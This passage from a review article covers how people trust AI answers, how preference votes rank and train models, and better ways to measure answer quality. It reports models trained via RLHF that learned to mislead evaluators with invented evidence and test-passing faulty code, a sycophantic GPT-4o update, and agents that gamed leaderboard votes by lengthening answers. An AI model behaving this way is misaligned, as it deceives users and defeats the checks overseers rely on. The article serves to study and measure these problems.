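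Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Their main evidence is Experiment 4, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions to persuade. The participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, and all received feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people with the AI adopted its answer, compared with 50% of people with a human. After four correct answers, the AI's rate was 90%, which was not significantly higher.

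The researchers point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because the AI argued for the truth, which is easier, about 80% of the time in the first conversations but only about half the time in the last ones. When they compared the last conversations with first conversations in which the AI was also right half the time, its success rate rose significantly, from 74% to 90%. When they instead used all the first conversations and adjusted statistically for whether the AI was arguing for the truth, the increase was only marginally significant. A good record may therefore raise trust somewhat.

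Reliability ratings in Experiment 4 were also higher after good performance. An AI that had been right every time scored 5.4 and one that had been right half the time scored 4.0, a much larger gap than in Experiment 1. The corresponding scores for human advisers, 4.3 and 3.8, did not differ significantly. Both the AI and its users were different from those in Experiment 1, so it is hard to say why the ratings reflected accuracy better.

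People can lower their trust ratings without understanding what went wrong. In Experiment 1, students with the always-wrong assistant thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9), which was the true explanation. Checking the next answer might be a reasonable response to a suspected mistake, but someone who suspects deception should probably stop using the assistant.

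Learning the truth can also cancel the effects of presentation. In their experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues asked 5,151 people for ratings before and after telling them whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Different ways of showing sources or confidence had small effects on the first ratings and no detectable effects on the second. If this also happens outside experiments, presentation will keep influencing people only when they don't find out whether the answer was correct.

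Experience with a system can lower trust gradually. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users' trust fell over 15 examples of an AI system's work, but the decline was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for which version of the experiment each person saw.

### Errors people notice by themselves

People can sometimes detect false advice without feedback. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, when the assistant had no track record, it persuaded 88% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Across first conversations in all four experiments, the figures were 82% and 60%.

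This advantage for true claims depends on how sure people are of their own answer. Across the experiments, the AI was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade people of a true claim than a false one when they were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more likely when they were 50% confident. Most people consult a chatbot about things they aren't sure of, so the advantage will often be missing when they need it. Students' confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Students who said they had studied a subject were no better at resisting persuasion about it, although students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat better.

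The students in Experiment 2 also gave the always-right assistant a significantly lower error rating than the other two. "How often was it wrong?" may therefore detect differences in accuracy better than "Would you follow its advice?" But in Experiment 3, error ratings depended on the assistant's accuracy only when students had feedback, so it is too early to replace the second question with the first.

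Oddly, students resisted some of the false claims but then followed the assistant anyway. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 53% of the students who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the always-right one. In the fifth conversation, both persuaded about 90%. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

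Another, simpler explanation is that students were close to guessing on the last question, and someone guessing between two answers should follow any adviser they believe is right more than half the time. A student might have lowered their estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 60% and still followed it. Their choice of answer wouldn't show this change, but a rating might, which could be why Jones and colleagues found ratings generally more sensitive than behaviour. Guessing can't explain Experiment 3, however, where students were almost certain of their last answers and still didn't become warier of an assistant that had always been wrong.

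### How far this applies to everyday use

The evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes entirely from undergraduates at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. The researchers chose hard questions, which students got right only about half the time, and didn't pay for correct answers. GPT-4.5 was also instructed to win, and it rarely expressed doubt or gave up its answer when a user objected. An ordinary chatbot that makes an honest mistake may do either, so students might have noticed more of its errors.

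The researchers also told the students not to use Google or textbooks, and excluded those who admitted to looking things up. Experiment 2 therefore shows what happens when nobody checks anything, while Experiment 1 shows what happens when everyone immediately learns the truth. Everyday use falls somewhere between the two, depending on how often people check.

Suppose a user checks one answer in ten and catches every error in the answers they check. They will find an error about once every 20 answers if the assistant is right half the time (1 / (0.1 × 0.5)), and about once every 200 if it is right 95% of the time. At three questions a day, a user of the more accurate assistant would take more than two months, on average, to find the first error, and would have missed about nine others by then.

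## What happens when ratings rank and train models

Leaderboards and developers can pool the judgements of thousands of people, which cover many more answers than any one user sees. But if most people favour long answers or answers with many links, a ranking built from their judgements will favour models that write that way, and developers who train a model on the same judgements will teach it to do the same.

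### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a well-known public leaderboard, uses preference votes instead of trust ratings. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Statisticians then turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from wins and losses. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

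P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance, and a model 100 points ahead has a 64% chance.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran a leaderboard of this kind, and one pair of models from it shows how the formula works. In the final round of voting, NVIDIA's own chat model won 39 of its 65 contests with a model that an AI agent had trained, and lost 18. The other eight were ties or votes that both answers were bad. The researchers count each of these as half a win, so NVIDIA's model scored 43 out of 65 and its rival 22. The gap in ratings that fits these votes is

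400 × log10(43/22) = 116 points

With many models, the same method finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

A person who gives high marks to everything inflates trust ratings but not votes, because a voter has to choose between two answers. When the answers contradict each other, the voter also learns that at least one must be wrong.

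A vote compares two answers but doesn't measure how good either one is. The better of two false answers earns a full win, and a vote that both are bad has the same effect as a tie between two excellent answers. If every model on a leaderboard became much more accurate, their ratings might not change. Voters may also choose an answer because they find it funnier or easier to read, even if they don't trust it.

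### Votes for answers with citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 on answers from models that search the web. Only 19% of the questions were simple requests for a fact. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some disagreement is reasonable because the person who asked a question knows best what they wanted.

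The researchers tested which features were associated with winning by adding differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature won more often than the models' ratings alone would predict. The coefficient was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations. Length mattered about half as much for factual questions.

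For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, read the cited pages, and labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If these are log-odds, as is usual, one standard deviation more of either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

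Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That is probably too strong, because the evidence is correlational. Answers with many citations of any kind may also be longer or more thorough, and people may have voted for the thoroughness. Labelling errors could also have made the two coefficients look more alike than they are, by putting some supporting citations in the irrelevant group and vice versa. In experiments that replaced real citations with random ones, most of the gain in trust seemed to disappear. Still, developers relying on the votes would have had almost no reason to remove irrelevant citations.

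The type of source also mattered. Answers that cited programming sites, blogs or social media did slightly better than expected, and those citing Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events. In these cases, voters may have been right to prefer answers that cited less prestigious sources.

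### Why researchers voted differently

Researchers seem to have different tastes in citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed votes on answers to scientific questions from two datasets, SciArena (12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers) and ResearchQA (169 by annotators with PhD-level training). Voters in both had access to the cited sources.

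The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it defines as

diversity = −Σ p_i log2(p_i)

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper eight times has a diversity of 0. An answer that cites four papers twice each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers once each.

The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, with the other features held constant.

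| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

A mismatched citation is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry with no matching number in the text. Voters can notice this without opening a source, so the penalty shows that they paid attention to the references, but not that they checked whether the sources supported the claims. The ResearchQA estimates are also imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for the number of citations runs from −12.9 to almost zero.

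Part of the apparent conflict with Search Arena comes from how the two analyses treat source diversity. Hou and colleagues hold diversity constant, so their negative result for the number of citations mainly concerns answers that cite the same sources repeatedly. Search Arena's analysis doesn't measure diversity separately, so its coefficient for citations combines the benefit of new sources with any negative effect of repetition. People in both settings could like answers that draw on more sources and dislike repeated citations.

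The tasks also differed. In SciArena, both models received the same papers, so extra citations didn't mean that a model had done more research. In Search Arena, the models searched for themselves. One of Perplexity's models won 64% of its contests when it could retrieve more web content and 58% when it retrieved less. More citations may therefore have indicated a better-informed answer.

Access to sources is a less convincing explanation, because Search Arena's answers cited web pages that voters could often have opened too. Expertise could matter more. A researcher may recognise a paper from its title and know whether it is relevant, while someone new to the subject would have to open it. But each dataset had different people voting on different answers, so the effects of expertise and task can't be separated. A better test would show the same pairs of answers to researchers and to the public,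 with working links for half of each group.

### What leaderboards adjust for

Leaderboards can't easily tell whether citations support an answer, but they can measure its length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control on Chatbot Arena. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, the model uses

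(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

and then puts the result on a standard scale. Dividing by the sum makes differences proportional. An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) is much longer than one of 20, but 520 tokens is nearly the same as 500.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while each of the others was 0.031 or less. Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time, a rating gap of 100 points, and A's answers are always longer by one standard deviation. The log of A's odds of winning is ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.326, which corresponds to a 58% chance of winning and a gap of 57 points. The adjusted rating predicts how often A would win if the two answers had the same style.

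The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from joint 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from joint 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. According to Huang and colleagues, the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, which also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

Other features can still affect the votes. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of Chatbot Arena's answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking when the researchers adjusted for tone and emoji as well as formatting. Some of this preference may be deserved, since users may want a friendly answer.

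The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Each standard deviation of additional bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning when the analysis adjusted only for formatting, and 11% when it also adjusted for length and language. Varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, but Chatbot Arena's original adjustment doesn't include it. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the public version of the leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

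The evidence doesn't settle whether adjusting for formatting improves the ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability, mostly in science, mathematics and programming. The adjusted ranking matched all seven slightly less well, but each difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.3 was missing from the broadest comparison, so its jump to first place remains untested.

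Style control can also discount real quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If good models tend to write full answers, the adjustment will underrate them.

Style control also adds no information about whether answers are true. Suppose two models write answers of the same length and format, but one makes up convincing details. If voters don't notice, that model keeps its whole advantage after the adjustment. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Adjusting for length could correct the penalty for short answers, but it wouldn't help evaluators notice factual errors.

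### Training on approval

Developers also use votes to change how models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. The first model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward is predicted approval, it reflects accuracy only as far as accuracy affects what people approve, unless the developer adds a separate check.

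People's weak ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones does the most harm when their ratings are used to rank and train models. People who read DeepSeek R1's full reasoning accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones. At those rates, people would approve 64.5% of the answers from a model that is right half the time. If the model made its wrong answers more convincing, so that people accepted 74% of them, approval would rise by 10 points. To gain the same 10 points through accuracy alone, the model would have to go from 50% correct to about 98%. If the two acceptance rates were further apart, improving accuracy would raise approval much more.

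Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can happen without anyone intending it. They trained models that are small by today's standards to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

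The researchers then paid people to judge whether the model's answers from before and after training were correct. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced each answer.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
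|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Assuming it did not change at all, the table shows where the extra approval came from. In programming, approval and evaluators' errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the newly approved programs were wrong. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, evaluators came to be wrong more than half the time, so they must also have rejected more correct answers than before.

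The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Wen and colleagues deliberately limited the evaluators' time, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. The programming result is only indirect evidence about human approval, because the reward came from tests the researchers chose as a stand-in for it. Developers can now check mathematics and code automatically, so the danger is greatest for questions where approval is the main evidence that an answer is right.

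Reward models can have biases of their own. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models trained on preferences favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that less than 1% biased data is enough to create a significant bias. Developers also use language models in place of human judges, but this doesn't remove the problem. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the scientific answers without access to the sources. On SciArena, three of them strongly favoured longer answers, although the researchers who rated the answers had shown no clear preference for length. None of the four significantly penalised ResearchQA's mismatched citations.

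### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The ratings are therefore a likely contributor, but the account doesn't show how much of the flattery they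 caused.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the training had worked, because the test relied on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of judgement used in training. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' responses were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

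The timing of the ratings may also have made them misleading. A user who asks whether to quit their job can rate an encouraging answer immediately, but won't know for months whether the advice was good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it blamed the problem on having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking for a rating later would help only if the user had learned more by then about whether the advice was good.

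Unlike the persuasive errors in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, flattery needn't contain a false statement. "That's a brave decision," for example, is hard to check against a source. An audit that counts factual errors, or a user who checks every fact, could miss flattery completely.

### Training on votes in 2026

In autumn 2026, Huang and colleagues asked ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, to each turn the same untuned NVIDIA model into an assistant. People then compared the results in blind votes. Each agent received 213 to 276 of the comparisons involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. The researchers didn't tell the agents what the votes showed.

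Eight of the ten models scored higher relative to NVIDIA's own chat model than before, even after adjusting for length and formatting. The median gain was 28 points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. Scores on 12 tests of ability, including knowledge, reasoning and programming, hardly changed.

| Agent that trained the model | Change in rating relative to NVIDIA's model (points) | Change on ability tests (points) | Median answer length before and after (tokens) |
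|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 → 322 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 → 305 |

The points for ability are percentages of the gap between the untuned model and NVIDIA's version. Across the ten models, the correlation between the change in votes and the change in ability was −0.19. Huang and colleagues call the two unrelated, but with only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The result therefore rules out only a very close link.

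Some agents treated length as a way to win votes. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its model's instructions and training data to produce longer answers. This was understandable, since the longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. Another agent used a reward model to choose between versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

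But longer answers can also be more useful. The first model trained by DeepSeek's agent often replied in a few words, and many of its users probably needed more. Its rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 below, which raised its expected share of wins against that model from 23% to 45%. The agents also used the votes to find faults such as unfinished answers, repetition and needless refusals. The model trained by Step's agent improved without writing more, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra kept its place with much shorter answers.

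A gain in votes could also hide a loss elsewhere. The model trained by MiniMax's agent gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 on the ability tests, mostly because it stopped using the answer format the tests required. Voters wouldn't care about the format, but they might care that the model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, with its score on a safety test rising from 2.6 to 24.5. Few people would discover this change by asking ordinary questions.

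The experiment doesn't show how much the votes themselves contributed, because every agent also had three more days of training and no comparison group had the extra training without votes. Huang and colleagues also didn't check the factual accuracy of the answers people voted on, so it isn't known whether the new models gave those users true answers more often.

More specific feedback can teach a model a more specific habit, such as where to put citations. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences most consistently, and most models gave sentences with numbers or names less weight than people did. Training five models on these choices moved three of them 9% to 12% closer to people's judgements and the other two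 slightly further away. A model trained this way may put citations where readers most want to check a claim, but the training doesn't teach it to choose sources that support the claim.

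## Better ways to measure answer quality and trust

A company that uses people's approval to rank or train models needs to know how much of that approval depends on accuracy. It can test this by adding errors to some answers and changing only the style of others. It can also replace the trust rating with a measure that can be checked against a right answer, though each alternative has its own drawbacks and errors.

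### Planting errors and changing the style

Any trust score can go through the same test:

1. Collect answers that experts have checked and found correct.
2. Copy each answer and insert one false statement, keeping the length, tone and links the same.
3. Make another copy with the original text, but change a link so that it leads to a page that doesn't support the claim.
4. Restyle the original and the false copy, for example with lists and bold text, without changing any facts or links.
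5. Show each person one version, chosen at random, and compare the average scores.

A score that measures accuracy should fall when the answer contains an error and stay the same when only the style changes. It should fall for a bad link only if the evaluator wants it to cover sourcing. The table gives invented results for two scores, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Version of the answer | Score A | Score B |
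|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Plain, one false statement | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Plain, correct, bad link | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Restyled, correct | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Restyled, one false statement | 7.7 | 5.9 |

Score A fails the test. An error lowers it by 0.1 points and restyling raises it by 0.8, so a restyled false answer scores higher than a plain correct one. An error lowers Score B by 1.2 points, and style barely affects it. A bad link also lowers Score B by 0.6 points, presumably because some raters opened the link.

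These differences need margins of error. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and 200 people see each version, the margin is about 0.4 points, so Score A's measured drop of 0.1 could reflect a true drop of 0.5 or none at all. A non-significant result is not enough to show that a score hasn't changed. The margin must also be narrow, and a margin of 0.1 would require about 3,000 people per version.

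Warren and colleagues came close to this test in an experiment where 5,151 people each saw either a correct or an incorrect version of a chatbot's answer. Trust was only 0.084 standard deviations higher for the correct versions, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.52. Displaying the chatbot's confidence as "high" or "low" instead of as a percentage raised trust by 0.132 standard deviations. The display format therefore affected trust at least as much as correctness did, even though one of the wrong answers gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug.

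Participants then learned whether the answer was right, and the gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers, measured with the same question, grew to 1.935 standard deviations, an AUC of about 0.91. The AUC had been low before that mainly because people didn't know which answers were right, so rewording the question would probably not have helped much.

The test result also depends on how noticeable the errors are, since obvious errors would lower almost any score. Irons and colleagues made their errors harder to spot by asking a language model for plausible but incorrect answers. One of the researchers then edited these to match the correct answers in format and level of detail. Invented errors may still be easier or harder to notice than those a model makes unprompted. An evaluator could therefore include some of the model's real mistakes and correct them to make the accurate copies.

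Restyling an answer also needs care, since replacing "may" with "will" changes what it claims. Participants should also learn the correct answers afterwards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, each student received a list of them at the end.

### Asking for a probability

A trust slider has no correct setting, but a probability can be right or wrong. An evaluator can ask, "What is the chance that this answer is correct?" and calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth:

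Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the probability a person gives that answer i is correct, y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and N is the number of answers. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) notes that saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

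*ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score for AI models because it rewards honest probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to people. Suppose someone believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Their expected penalty depends on what they say:

- If they say 70%, it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- If they say 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.
- If they say 50%, it is also 0.25.

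If their pay depends on the score, they do best by saying what they believe.

A single Brier score can still mislead. Ann, Ben and Cal, the three invented raters from the earlier example, would score 0.32, 0.25 and 0.36. Ben scores best and Cal worst, although Ben's ratings were useless for finding errors and Cal's could have been used to find them all. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen the Brier score, so an evaluator should also report calibration error and AUC.

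The score also depends on how accurate the model is. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person who says 95% for every answer gets a Brier score of about 0.05 without telling any answers apart. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing people with someone who always states the model's average accuracy:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score from always stating the average)

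This person's skill score is 0.

The main difficulty is that someone has to check whether each answer is correct, and decide how to judge a long answer with one wrong date. People may also understand the question differently. Some people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a chatbot's "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. It might be clearer to ask how many out of 100 such answers would be completely correct.

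Skipped questions can also inflate the score, because people tend to skip the hard ones. *ConfidenceBench* deals with the same problem in models by treating a refusal on a four-option question as a random guess made with 25% confidence.

### Measuring which advice people follow

People don't always act on the probabilities they state, so researchers also measure whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A simple count of accepted answers can be misleading, because someone who agrees with an AI may have reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer, see the advice, and answer again. They calculate two rates:

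Relative AI reliance = (switched to right advice) / (wrong at first, and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (kept the right answer) / (right at first, and the advice was wrong)

In one experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that misjudged half of them. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

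| | Advice only | Advice and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept the right answer despite wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting raised the rate at which participants switched to correct advice by nine percentage points (p = .05) but left trust almost unchanged. If the effect is real, the trust questionnaire did not detect it, despite its high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.89).

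Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people who saw only the advice could recognise when it was wrong, because they resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. But they also resisted right advice 70% of the time, so they hardly told the two apart. With highlighting, the gap between these rates was about eight points rather than two. Each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the wider gap could be due to chance.

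The rates at which people follow right advice and override wrong advice need to appear together, because a single combined figure can rise just because people follow more advice, as long as most of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, so there is no sign explanations helped them recognise it.

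Another single-number measure is "false trust", which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was 47.3% when people saw only DeepSeek R1's answer and 40.9% when they also saw arguments for and against it. But it falls as a model becomes more accurate, even if people's judgement stays the same.

Asking twice has its own problems. It leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agree at first, including those where the AI confirms a mistake. In the hotel experiment, this left only about four reviews per person for each rate. Giving a first answer may also make people think harder than usual, and many people consult a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had people answer before seeing the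 advice. Most of the studies also used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

Some switches are also guesses. For questions with two options, Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of a random switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Someone with a confidence of 0.2 would switch 40% of the time without being persuaded.

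Counting errors can also make sensible decisions look like mistakes. If nothing indicates when a very accurate AI is wrong, it makes sense to follow it every time, but the usual measures would count each wrong answer people followed as over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

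Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two options each. Fifty are calculations, and the AI is right on 45 of them. The other 50 are about the person's home town, and the AI is right on 15. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. An ideal person would follow it on the calculations and trust their own memory of the town, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 right answers.

Now suppose that a real person follows the AI on 40 of the calculations and 30 of the questions about the town, without noticing which individual answers are right. They would expect to get

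40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 60

This is 20 fewer right answers than the ideal. The person followed the AI 70 times, which could have given at most 72 right answers, if they had followed it on all the calculations and 20 of the other questions. The person therefore lost 8 right answers by relying on the AI too often and the other 12 by relying on it for the wrong questions.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment with questions from a law school admission test. Participants had followed the AI too often, but this only slightly reduced their performance. They lost more by following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have helped much. In another experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using human judgement. A study like that can't show much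 about how well people choose between the AI's answers and their own.

The drawback is that someone has to work out what an ideal person could have known. This is hard when every question involves a different text, because the data contain no repeated cases to learn from. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower estimate.

### Checking claims and citations

All these measures require someone to establish which answers are correct. For a long answer, an evaluator can split it into claims, look for independent evidence on each, and label each claim true, false or uncertain. To measure citation support, the evaluator opens each linked page and notes whether it supports the claim that cites it.

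Suppose an answer makes ten claims, nine of which are true. Eight have a citation, and six of the cited pages support the claim. The answer's accuracy is 90% and its citation support is 75%, but a reader could confirm only 60% of its claims from the links. None of these figures measures whether the answer left out something important, so omissions need a separate check. Errors should also be weighted by seriousness, since a wrong dose matters more than a misspelled name.

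Checking 1,000 answers with ten claims each would take about 127 hours at the speed of the participants who had the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Those participants already had the right source, a short article for general readers, so medical or legal claims would probably take much longer. Showing checkers only the most relevant paragraphs saves time and seems to work well for simple facts, but it may work less well for summaries, which draw on more of the text.

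Human checkers also make mistakes that distort the error rate. The results for people with the full article imply that they caught about 74% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 9% of the correct ones. Suppose people like them check 1,000 claims, 50 of which are false. They would flag about 37 of the false claims and 86 of the true ones, and report an error rate of 12% when the real rate is 5%. If the evaluator knows how often checkers make each kind of mistake, a simple formula corrects the result:

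True error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If checkers flag 12.25% of claims, and they catch 74% of false claims but wrongly flag 9% of true ones, the actual error rate is (0.1225 − 0.09) / (0.74 − 0.09) = 0.05, or 5%. An evaluator can estimate the 74% and 9% rates by mixing planted errors and known true claims into the checkers' work.

Experts should make fewer mistakes but may disagree about what counts as one. They shouldn't know who wrote an answer, since this seemed to affect the physicians' grades in the study by Shekar and colleagues. Evaluators should also have two experts grade some of the same claims independently. The percentage on which they agree can be deceptive when errors are rare. If each expert marked 95% of claims as true at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond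 chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 92% agreement, kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Software can check claims much faster than people can. Irons and colleagues report that tools for this, including FactScore, AlignScore and FactCC, have had varied success. Evaluators can also use a language model as a judge, but it may be biased towards its own work. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models estimate their confidence in an answer more accurately when it appears to come from a user. Even with the least affected method of estimating confidence, calibration error was 9.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Evaluators should therefore present each answer to the judge as someone else's, and preferably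 use a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the answer.

AI judges can also miss obvious problems, as they did with the mismatched citations in the study by Hou and colleagues. Planted errors are a good test for these judges too, but a judge trained on the same web pages as the chatbot may catch the planted errors and still miss the chatbot's real mistakes because it shares them. Human experts should check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including answers it marked as correct.

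### Where trust ratings are useful

Trust ratings take seconds to collect, need no answer key and can record things that only the user knows. They also help predict behaviour to some extent, since people who trust an AI more tend to follow its advice somewhat more often. But this depends on what people are asked to rate. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people's trust in the material they used to check the AI's answers was almost unrelated to how many answers they accepted (a correlation of .06).

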